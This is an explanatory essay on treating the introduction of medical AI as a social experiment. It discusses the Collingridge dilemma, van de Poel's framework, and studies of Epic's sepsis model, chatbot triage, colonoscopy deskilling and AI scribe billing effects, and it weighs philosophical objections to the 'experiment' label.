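# Medical AI as a social experiment: staged introduction, monitoring, halting rules and adaptive oversight

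## What does it mean to call the deployment of medical AI a social experiment?

Medical AI is software that learned its task from data and that people use to diagnose, predict, treat or advise. Developers can test it on stored scans and records before anyone relies on it, but some of its effects appear only when clinicians read its output during a shift and patients live with the decisions that follow. Philosophers of technology call the introduction of a technology into society a social experiment when its benefits, risks and ethical problems are still partly unknown. On this view, a hospital that switches on a new AI system is experimenting on the people in its care, whether or not anyone intended to.

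### Four kinds of system

An AI image reader analyses a scan and marks, for example, a suspected bleed in the brain, which a radiologist then checks. In December 2025, imaging tools made up 1,039 entries, nearly 80%, of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of authorised AI products, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reported in September that the full list had passed 1,600 entries.

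A risk score in the electronic patient record combines vital signs, laboratory results and other entries into a number, such as the chance that a patient will soon develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It may alert a nurse when the number passes a threshold. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI built into their records, according to ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for technology policy.

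Language-model assistants for clinicians use the same technology as ChatGPT. They draft notes, condense long charts and summarise the research on a treatment. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39% of physicians said they used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, up from 13% two years earlier. The respondents were volunteers reporting their own use, so the upward trend is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

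Anyone with a phone can also ask a public health chatbot about a rash or chest pain. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 29% turned to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. A radiologist, nurse or doctor can overrule an image reader, a risk score or an AI assistant, but nobody checks a public chatbot's answer before it reaches the user.

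### The control dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a problem in steering new technologies, now called the control dilemma. While a technology is young, people can still change it easily, but they do not know what its social effects will be. Once the effects are clear, the technology is often so entrenched that the bad ones are hard to undo.

A hypothetical hospital introduces a new sepsis score. In the first week it could easily move the alarm threshold, limit the score to two wards or drop it, but it would have almost no evidence for choosing between these options. Five years later it may have plenty of evidence, but by then it has also trained its nurses on the score, cut the checks that the score replaced and signed a long contract with the vendor. This is lock-in, which means that withdrawing or replacing a technology has become very difficult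 or expensive.

Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, distinguishes two answers to the dilemma. The first, which most approaches of recent decades follow, is to anticipate better. Researchers study the likely consequences before launch, as in the ethics programmes that accompanied the Human Genome Project, and designers try to remove the harmful ones. Van de Poel considers the aim laudable but the method limited, because some consequences remain unknown. Anticipation can also draw attention to dramatic but improbable scenarios, such as the "grey goo" of nanotechnology, in which self-replicating nanorobots consume all matter on Earth. Eric Drexler, who developed that scenario, has admitted that it is not very likely and that other concerns deserve more attention.

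The alternative is to introduce the technology in small steps, watch what happens, and use the lessons to change both the technology and the way it is introduced. Van de Poel traces this approach to several thinkers who were concerned with broader matters. Karl Popper argued for "piecemeal social engineering", in which a society tries out reforms in one limited part of itself and corrects them as errors show up. The political scientist Charles Lindblom held that planners lack the information for comprehensive plans and can usually do no better than muddle through in limited steps. Collingridge himself later supported this approach, attributing a number of costly technical failures to a lack of flexibility and trial-and-error learning.

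Anticipation addresses only the ignorance of the early phase. Gradual introduction addresses both halves of the dilemma because it provides some of the evidence earlier, while few people face the risk and withdrawal is still easy. However, the first patients bear risks that nobody can fully describe to them. Anticipation also remains necessary, and van de Poel wants developers to exhaust laboratory and field tests before they expose anyone else.

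### Where the idea comes from

The idea that societies experiment on themselves predates the debate about technology. In the first half of the twentieth century, the philosopher John Dewey described policy measures as a kind of experiment. The Chicago sociologist Albion Small remarked that laboratory scientists arrange their own experiments, while social scientists mostly have theirs "arranged for" them. A narrower use of "social experiment" developed in the United States around the income maintenance experiments of 1968 to 1982, which researchers set up as far as possible as randomised trials with a control group. This section uses the philosophers' broader sense, which covers introductions of technology that have no control group and no researcher in charge.

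That sense entered engineering ethics with Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger's textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983), which described engineering as a form of social experimentation. They concluded that the people exposed should give informed consent, as the subjects of a medical experiment do. Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer, in *Society as a Laboratory* (1994), wrote of "real-world experiments" and focused mainly on how unpredictable the risks of new technologies are. In 2007 an expert group that reported to the European Commission complained that public debate usually leaves out the fact that Europeans live "in an unavoidably experimental state". The group argued that serious ethical questions follow if citizens routinely become subjects in "experiments which are not called by name".

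A Dutch research programme took up those questions between 2011 and 2016. Its starting point, set out in 4TU.Ethics' *New Technologies as Social Experiments*, was that supporters and opponents of a technology both wrongly treat its introduction as a single yes-or-no decision, when it is closer to an experiment that continues for as long as people keep learning about the effects. *Responsible Management of Social Experiments* (Robaey and Simons, 2015), a paper from the same programme, compared existing policies for uncertain technologies with six values and found that justice was the most lacking.

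Most of the early technologies studied as social experiments were in nuclear power, nanotechnology and genetically modified crops, and none were clinical software. Van de Poel built his framework by extending the ethics of medical research, including the Nuremberg Code and the Helsinki Declaration, to technology in general. Applying the framework to medical AI returns these ideas to hospitals, where institutions for reviewing experiments already exist but do not automatically treat a software installation as one.

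### De facto and deliberate experiments

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when there is only limited operational experience with it, so that nobody can straightforwardly judge its social benefits and risks from experience. Google Glass, the camera-equipped spectacles, met this definition, but a new bridge of a known design does not. He concedes that the line is hard to draw, because the amount of experience needed depends on the effect in question. For example, engineers have learned a lot about running reactors from more than fifty years of nuclear power, but very little about storing waste for up to 10,000 years.

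Experience with medical AI is similarly uneven. A radiology department can learn within months how often its image reader misses a fracture. It will take much longer to find out whether doctors who train with such a tool can still read scans well without it. In the American Medical Association survey, 70% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned about a loss of skills among students and residents. A product can therefore be experimental in some respects but not others. A major software update may also make some of the experience with it obsolete.

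Van de Poel regards every introduction of a new technology as a de facto experiment, because even careful anticipation leaves room for surprises. Each introduction exposes people to unknown effects, even if nobody planned, monitored or approved it as an experiment. In a deliberate experiment, someone sets up the introduction to observe its effects, contain them and learn from them. For example, two hospitals might buy the same sepsis score. One turns it on everywhere at once and keeps no record of what the alerts lead to. The other starts with two wards, logs each alert and the nurse's response, and names the person who may switch the score off. Patients in both hospitals face the same unknowns, but only the second hospital is likely to find out if the score harms them, and it can stop sooner.

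In practice, the difference between a deliberate experiment and a de facto one is a matter of degree. ASTP found that most US hospitals evaluate predictive models for accuracy and bias and check them after installation, but fewer do so for all or most of their models. The same hospital may well run a fairly deliberate experiment with its sepsis score and a de facto one with the tool that predicts missed appointments. Van de Poel lists sixteen conditions that would make such an experiment acceptable. *Editors' Overview* (Doorn, Spruit and Robaey, 2016) reports that some of his colleagues question how far the scientific notion of an experiment applies to cases like these.

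### The idea reaches health care

Joschka Haltaufderheide and Robert Ranisch, ethicists at the University of Potsdam, applied the term "social experiment" to language models in medicine. For *The ethics of ChatGPT in medicine and healthcare* (2024), they searched databases and preprint servers in July 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT's release. They kept 53 of the 796 records they found. These described uses in diagnosis, treatment, patient advice, paperwork, research and public health. The hoped-for benefits were faster work and better access to information. The concerns were bias, privacy, opacity and, above all, convincing but false answers.

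The two ethicists found a lot of testing and hardly any real clinical use. They judged that some of the research owed more to "experimental curiosity" than to sound method, and that researchers at times pushed the limits of what is acceptable by entering real patient data into systems such as ChatGPT. They proposed to regard the whole development as a social experiment, meaning that its full benefits, risks and ethical issues become evident only after widespread adoption. They used the term descriptively, and it does not by itself condemn anyone. But they did argue from it that health care should introduce these models iteratively, as a process of learning, and within ethical limits, which professional duties towards patients make especially firm.

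The review is weaker evidence than its 53 records suggest. Only 23 were original articles, including theoretical papers, and most of the others were letters, editorials, reviews and comments. Many of the records had not been peer reviewed. In their discussion, the reviewers offer "social experiment" as their own interpretation, which no count of records could confirm. Their description is also in tension with their remedy of proceeding in small steps, because if some effects become visible only after widespread adoption, even a carefully run trial on two wards will miss them. Small steps can reveal that a tool gives dangerous advice to one patient in fifty, but they are much less likely to show what happens when a third of the population asks a chatbot before calling a doctor.

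Public chatbots, meanwhile, were not introduced in small steps. Ranisch returned to the comparison in a University of Potsdam interview, *My Doctor, the Chatbot* (2026), likening their large-scale use to "a huge real-world experiment". He said that chatbots assess symptoms well under ideal conditions but much less reliably when ordinary people consult them.

### How drugs reach patients, and how software does

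The word "experiment" gets much of its force from a contrast with drugs, which are tested in randomised trials. In such a trial, chance decides which patients receive the new treatment and which receive the usual one or a placebo. The two groups therefore tend to resemble each other in age, severity of illness and everything else, including traits that no one thought to measure. If their outcomes then differ by more than luck would explain, the treatment is the likely cause. A hospital that only compares deaths before and after it installs a risk score cannot attribute a change to the score with the same confidence, because the flu season may have been milder or the hospital may have hired more nurses.

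Trials have to be large because luck alone can produce a difference between groups. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 patients die under usual care and 60 of 1,000 die under the new treatment. The estimated benefit is two percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92/1,000 + 0.06 × 0.94/1,000), or about 2.2 points, so a trial of 2,000 people could not rule out that the treatment does nothing. With 10,000 patients in each group, the margin shrinks to 0.7 points.

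A new drug normally goes through a sequence of such tests before doctors may prescribe it. After laboratory and animal work, researchers give it to a small number of people to study safety and dose, then to a larger group of patients to look for signs of benefit, and then to hundreds or thousands in randomised comparisons. The regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve the drug. Rare side effects may still appear after approval, so patients who take a new drug also face some unknowns. But there is usually evidence by then that the drug helps, and the molecule stays the same after approval.

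Most AI medical devices on the FDA's list reached the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a clinical trial. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices then on the list (96%) had come through this procedure. The FDA regulates only a subset of health AI as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), so other software never comes before the agency.

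Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. He could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward in time. Three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. He searched only one trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and one index of publications, so he will have missed some studies. But even if the true number were ten times higher, about 98% of the devices would still lack such an evaluation. Mortality would, however, be an odd measure for a tool that only sharpens scans.

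Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that some researchers consider conventional trials, like those used for drugs, too slow, costly and rigid for clinical software. A sepsis alert that works in one hospital may fail in another with different staffing, and its code may change a dozen times before the trial results are in. These researchers would prefer trials embedded in routine care, quick comparisons between versions of a tool, and continuous monitoring. These methods gather much of their evidence after the software has entered the clinic, from people who came for treatment.

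## Why are the effects of medical AI hard to predict before it is used in care?

Developers cannot predict all the effects of a medical AI system by testing it on stored data, because the effects depend on more than the software. They also depend on the patients and records at each hospital, the people who act on the output, the managers and insurers who adjust to it, and what the maker changes in the next version. Researchers have documented cases of each. Some of these cases support the claim that nobody could have known the effects in advance, while others show only that nobody had checked for them.

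### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

People can lack knowledge of an effect in three ways. Under risk, they know what can happen and how likely it is. A hospital that has compared an AI image reader with expert radiologists on 10,000 of its own scans can estimate how many bleeds the AI will miss next year. Under uncertainty, people know what can happen but not how likely it is. The same hospital may suspect that its radiologists will look less carefully once the AI is running, but be unable to estimate the likelihood. Under ignorance, nobody has thought of the effect. The companies that introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930 were not monitoring the ozone layer, and chemists recognised the danger only in the 1970s.

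Testing is good at turning uncertainty into risk, because testers who know what to look for can count how often it happens. It does much less to reduce ignorance, because testers have to choose what to measure and can't choose effects they haven't thought of.

### Patients, equipment and records differ between sites

Epic Systems, a large US vendor of electronic patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculated a new score for each patient every 15 minutes from entries in the record. Epic had studied it at three sites and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

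For *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model's scores for 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a score of 6 or higher, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 of the alerts, about one in eight, concerned a patient with sepsis. The model identified 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the group in which an alert could have helped most. They made up 7% of the sepsis cases.

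Part of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a score that rises after the order looks accurate in stored data but gives the doctor little new information.

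The model has also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled three studies with 922,754 patients or stays and found an AUROC of 0.65. Its heterogeneity index was 99.7%, which means that almost all the variation between sites reflected real differences rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUROCs in individual validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

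Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It was built with a different method, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model before switching it on. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the alarm threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

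| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version was clearly better, but a threshold from one site would be badly wrong at another. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues suggest that the sites differed partly because sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis that patients arrive with, and because the two sites made up only of specialist referral hospitals had sicker, more complicated patients. Laboratory routines also mattered. During the first hour, the score is reliable only if a blood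 count is available, and the researchers had to leave out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases because it was not.

Even a model that was equally accurate everywhere would behave differently from one hospital to the next, because sepsis is more common in some hospitals than in others. The share of flagged patients who really have sepsis is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

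Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, specificity is the share of patients without sepsis that it does not flag, and prevalence is the share of all patients who have sepsis. With Michigan's sensitivity of 0.60, specificity of 0.83 and prevalence of 4.1%, 13% of flagged patients would have sepsis. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that share would be 19% at Oregon's prevalence and only 6% at MetroHealth's. Nurses at MetroHealth would see about fifteen false alarms for every true one, and might well stop responding.

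### People change what a system achieves

A system can also be accurate at the site where people use it and still fail to help them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a reader should consider. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

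When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models' answers included a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these people did and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

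In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so roughly a quarter of the models' success was lost because of what users told them and how the models interpreted it. About half of what remained was then lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out important details. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

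The participants were healthy people playing patients. Someone with real chest pain may describe it more fully, or may panic and describe it worse. The models date from 2024 and companies have since replaced them with much stronger ones, so the percentages are little guide to how people would do with a chatbot of late 2026. The more lasting finding is likely to be that a model's score alone is not enough to predict how well its users will do, though the gap needs to be measured again for each generation of models.

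Over a longer period, using AI may also change how well professionals work without it. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

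The study had no control group of centres without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the result. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, less than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Either their skills had declined more than the tool could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

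Later studies have not confirmed the decline. In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. The difference between their rates before and after the AI period almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI period had ended, whereas the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so a loss of skill might be real but temporary.

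A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, examined a centre with AI in half of its examination rooms, an arrangement much closer to the Polish one. In 4,712 matched patients over three years, detection without AI did not decline. But doctors may have improved for other reasons over those three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review, found direct evidence of lost skills only in the Polish study. It treats that evidence as an early signal, which seems about right.

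### Institutions respond

AI scribes, which listen to a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the clinical note, have an obvious benefit for clinicians. Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI enabled scribing* cites a study of 263 clinicians in which the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. But in the United States the note is also used for billing. Clinics charge for an office visit at one of several levels, depending on how complex the visit was. A scribe that records every problem a patient mentions can therefore move a visit from a medium billing level to a high one, even though the doctor did nothing differently.

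Trilliant Health, a market research company, looked for this effect in insurance claims from 2018 to 2024 at six large health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. Visits had shifted towards higher levels at all six. The share of high-level visits rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones, according to *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*, a summary by the software vendor HCC Buddy. This is weak evidence that AI scribes caused the shift, because the period starts well before most clinics had them and the national rules for choosing a visit's level changed in 2021. Trilliant's research chief, Allison Oakes, discussed the result in Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, which says that higher codes may reflect more accurate notes rather than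 deliberate overbilling.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute concluded that AI scribes and billing tools are raising health care costs, as Bruce (2026) reported in October in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*. At one health system, revenue rose by $1,004 per clinician per month. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, estimated that AI-assisted coding in hospitals had added $942 million to its members' costs through 2025 (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*). About 70% of that came from secondary diagnoses, such as anaemia after major bowel surgery, which a tool can pick up from a single laboratory value (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add ...*). The association found no matching change in the care patients received.

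Hospitals dispute this reading. The American Hospital Association said the analysis lacked the context to judge the tools' effects. A recorded condition can be real even if it led to no expensive treatment. HFMA, the US association for health care finance managers, quoted one such objection about anaemia after childbirth, which doctors often manage with iron or observation instead of a transfusion. Makers of the tools blame the billing system itself, according to LaPointe (2026) in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. Everyone who has produced or rejected a dollar figure has money at stake, and no one can tell from the claims data whether hospitals are now overbilling or have stopped underbilling.

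Insurers have begun to respond with their own automation. From 1 October 2025, Cigna could lower certain visit codes by one level when the claim did not support the higher one, according to *Some Health Plans Automatically Downcode Office Visit Claims* (2025). The American Hospital Association objects in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that such programmes often cut payments without anyone reading the medical record. Maryland fined Cigna $80,000 and ordered it to stop, and the California Medical Association got several insurers' policies paused, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *States challenge private insurer E/M downcoding*.

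Insurers and doctors argued over billing codes long before AI scribes existed, so the scribes are at most one cause of these rules. But the sequence shows how a tool can affect people who don't use it. Clinics buy software to save their doctors an hour of typing. The average bill rises across many clinics, an insurer responds with a blanket rule, and a doctor who still types her own notes is paid less for a long visit. Patients, employers and taxpayers may end up paying for higher reimbursement, the US Government Accountability Office warns, though none of them agreed to try an AI scribe.

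### The product changes, or people use it for something else

The name "Epic Sepsis Model" can now refer to either of two quite different products. The first version added up weighted entries from the patient's record. The second combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own patients. At the four sites that Wong and colleagues studied, the new version triggered the alerts while the old one kept running in the background, so the two could be compared directly. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. Of the patients the old version flagged, 7% to 14% had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% of those the new version flagged.

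The update improved the model, so the poor results of 2021 no longer applied to hospitals that installed it. An update can also make a good result obsolete. Evidence on both versions came late. The Michigan study appeared three years after the first version's release, and the first large validation of the second version at several sites came almost four years after its release. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one. All four study sites had tuned the new model, so the results do not show how well it works in a hospital that skips this step.

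The developer of a general-purpose language model has no complete list of things to test, because people can ask the model about anything, anywhere. ChatGPT was not built for any of the medical uses that Haltaufderheide and Ranisch found in their review. Some of the errors that Bean and colleagues recorded look like those of a product that was not designed for a particular setting. In one conversation with a participant in Britain, a model recommended calling part of a US telephone number and then the Australian emergency number. The developer of a dedicated British triage service would have tested for this error.

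The study also illustrates the problem of timing, since the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024 but published in 2026. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people who use those models will do better.

### Which of these failures would earlier testing have caught?

The first Epic model is the best-known case of the four and the weakest evidence for unpredictability. The Michigan researchers needed only scores and records that the hospital already held. Any hospital could have done the same by running the model silently on current patients before letting its alerts reach nurses. Everyone involved knew that a sepsis score can miss cases and raise false alarms, but they had no local figures for either. A routine check would have turned this uncertainty into risk. The case does support the narrower claim that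 a vendor's test at three sites cannot replace a test at a fourth.

The chatbot failure could also have been discovered in advance, but only by testing with real users. Bean and colleagues also tried two methods without human users. They gave the models 236 questions from a medical licensing benchmark on the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% where human users succeeded less than 20% of the time. They then replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients chose the right action in 57.3% of conversations, well above the human rate, and their results on each scenario barely predicted how people would do. The human participants did not have to be ill. They earned £2.25 each, about £3,000 in total, and data collection took less than eight weeks. A company that releases a health chatbot without such a test cannot plausibly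 claim that the problem was unknowable.

Lost skills are harder to test for. Doctors have to work with a tool for months before they can become dependent on it, so nobody can observe the effect without using the tool in care. The usual randomised trial could even conceal the loss, because it compares examinations with AI to examinations without it, often by the same doctors. If those doctors have become worse at working alone, the comparison group performs below the old standard and the AI looks more useful than it is, as Budzyń and colleagues point out. A better design would compare clinics that have the tool with clinics that have never had it, and follow both over time. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy had warned of lost skills in 2019, two years before the Polish centres installed their systems.

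The effect of AI scribes on billing comes closest to one that prior testing could not have revealed. A trial at one clinic might show that its own bills go up, but not how an insurer will respond once thousands of clinics send higher bills, because the insurer has no reason to respond to one clinic. An economist could still have guessed that bills would rise. According to an analysis in JAMA Health Forum, described in *AI scribes boost physician RVUs* (2026), vendors often advertise scribes as a route to "higher-intensity billing", and the organisation that adopts one stands to keep most of the extra money. But nobody could have worked out beforehand how large the increase would be, how insurers would respond or who would bear the cost.

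A maker can test each new version before release, and a hospital can repeat its local check if it learns of the change and has the staff. But testing cannot cover a version that does not exist yet or a use that no one has proposed.

The evidence therefore only partly supports the argument that the effects of medical AI cannot be known until it is used in care. The argument is convincing for effects that depend on time, large numbers of users or a reaction from someone outside the clinic, but unconvincing for poor accuracy at a new site or users who cannot understand the output. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care*, argue without data of their own that the central ethical problem with language models is how reliance on them becomes part of an institution's routine, and that better accuracy will not remove this problem. The billing dispute fits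 their view better than the colonoscopy studies do, since a more accurate scribe might raise bills even further.

None of these cases is clearly an example of ignorance in the strict sense, because someone had raised each concern or could easily have done so. This is partly because investigators have to name an outcome before they can measure it, so an effect nobody has thought of will rarely appear in a published study. The lack of documented surprises is therefore weak evidence that medical AI has produced none.

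## Does the label add anything, and what conditions follow from it?

A hospital manager can accept that some effects of new software appear only in use and still deny that the hospital is running an experiment. Three philosophers have given reasons to doubt that "experiment" is the right word. This matters in practice because van de Poel takes his conditions for introducing a technology from the ethics of medical experiments. If introducing an AI system is not an experiment, he needs another reason to apply those conditions.

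### Nobody controls the system from outside

According to Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, experimenters in both physics and the social sciences choose what kind of system to study and keep it the same until the experiment ends. They control the conditions, for example by deciding which group receives a treatment, but not the result, since there would then be no point in running the experiment. Because they are not part of what they study, they can start the experiment, change one thing and stop it from outside.

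Kroes argues that new technologies often don't allow this, because many of them work only as part of a socio-technical system, such as electricity supply or public transport, which depends on people, rules and organisations as much as on hardware. The people involved may disagree about what the system is for, and so about where its boundaries lie. Operators can go on strike or depart from a protocol they find immoral, and others redesign parts of the system from within. The whole system may also behave in ways that nobody can derive from its parts, as may be the case in large blackouts.

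An emergency department fits this description well. Software that ranks patients by urgency affects them mainly through the nurses, who may follow it, ignore it or learn to phrase their notes to get the rank they want. A manager may start using the ranks to plan shifts. People outside the clinic can also react, as insurers did when they responded to AI scribes by cutting payments.

The word "experiment" is appealing partly because people can stop an experiment. Kroes points out that stopping one does not restore the original state, since a beam that has buckled in a load test stays buckled. An unexpected event can also destroy the means of control, as happened in the test that led to the Chernobyl disaster. A hospital can quickly switch off software that ranks patients, but if its nurses have lost practice at ranking patients themselves, they will need time to regain it.

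Kroes considers a looser notion that may suit new technologies better, the "design experiment", a term he takes from Ansell. In a design experiment, practitioners experiment on their own practice, accept that they cannot isolate single causes, and refine the intervention in repeated cycles. This is close to what advocates of gradual introduction want hospitals to do. But Kroes doubts that it counts as an experiment, because people who change the system halfway through no longer know what they are learning about. If a hospital had switched versions of the Epic Sepsis Model in the middle of a study, for example, its results would have mixed the two. Recording the version behind every alert and analysing the versions separately would partly solve this problem.

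How far Kroes's argument applies depends on the size of the system. A hospital that runs a score silently has almost as much control as a laboratory. It has less once nurses on two wards see the alerts, and the company behind a public chatbot has very little control over what millions of users do with the answers. Doorn and colleagues describe a possible solution from Viola Schiaffonati, who distinguishes control through anticipation from control exercised after a technology has entered society. Gradual introduction relies heavily on the second kind. Kroes has still shown that calling the introduction of a technology an "experiment" does not guarantee that anyone can stop it or learn from it, so someone has to arrange for both.

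### An experiment needs a set-up

Hansson (2015), in *Experiments*, defines an experiment as an intervention whose outcome is predictable in at least some respects, so that other people can repeat it. He distinguishes two purposes. An epistemic experiment is done to learn how the world works, as when physicists accelerate particles to see how they interact. A directly action-guiding experiment is done to test whether an action achieves a practical goal. For the second kind, the outcome must be something people want, and the intervention must be one they might later use in ordinary life to get it. A clinical trial of a painkiller meets both criteria.

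Action-guiding experiments are much older than science. The builders of Gothic cathedrals made pillars a little slimmer than in earlier cathedrals and used cracks in the mortar to find where the structure needed more support. The justification for such experiments is also simpler. To find out whether doing X achieves Y, one does X and looks for Y. Hansson adds that the answer depends very little on theory. If a competent trial shows that a drug does not work, it does not matter how good the biochemical reasons for expecting success were.

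On this account, a hospital can run a genuine experiment without a laboratory. A department that uses ranking software to find out whether the sickest patients see a doctor sooner would be running an action-guiding experiment, provided that someone has set things up so that the result can be observed. Hansson describes a case where this condition was not met. Israel raised the speed limit on roads between towns from 90 to 100 kilometres per hour in 1993 and to 110 in 1995, and road deaths rose. The director of the Road Safety Authority called the change an "experiment", but it had no study design, no protocol and no cut-off point for ending it early. Physicians unsuccessfully demanded the kind of ethical review that medical experiments undergo.

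In the terms used so far, the higher speed limit was a de facto experiment. Hansson would not call it an experiment, and he has a point that "de facto experiment" is slightly misleading. It suggests that somebody is learning something, when it only means that people face unknown effects.

### Does a new question replace the old one?

In *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?*, Peterson (2017) criticised three possible motives for using the label. He had argued against it since 2013 in *Ethics, Policy & Environment*. He objected that it draws attention to the rhetoric of debates about technology, which he considered irrelevant to the traditional question of whether a technology is morally acceptable. On his view, people who call nuclear power an experiment still have to answer that question.

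*Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, Oxford University Press' summary of a chapter in Peterson's textbook, contrasts the old question of whether technology X is ethically acceptable with the new question of whether it is an ethically acceptable social experiment. According to the summary, the new question might be easier to answer, but nobody has formally tested the approach in an institution. The United States did try the older approach, formal assessment before a technology is introduced, in an institution between 1972 and 1995.

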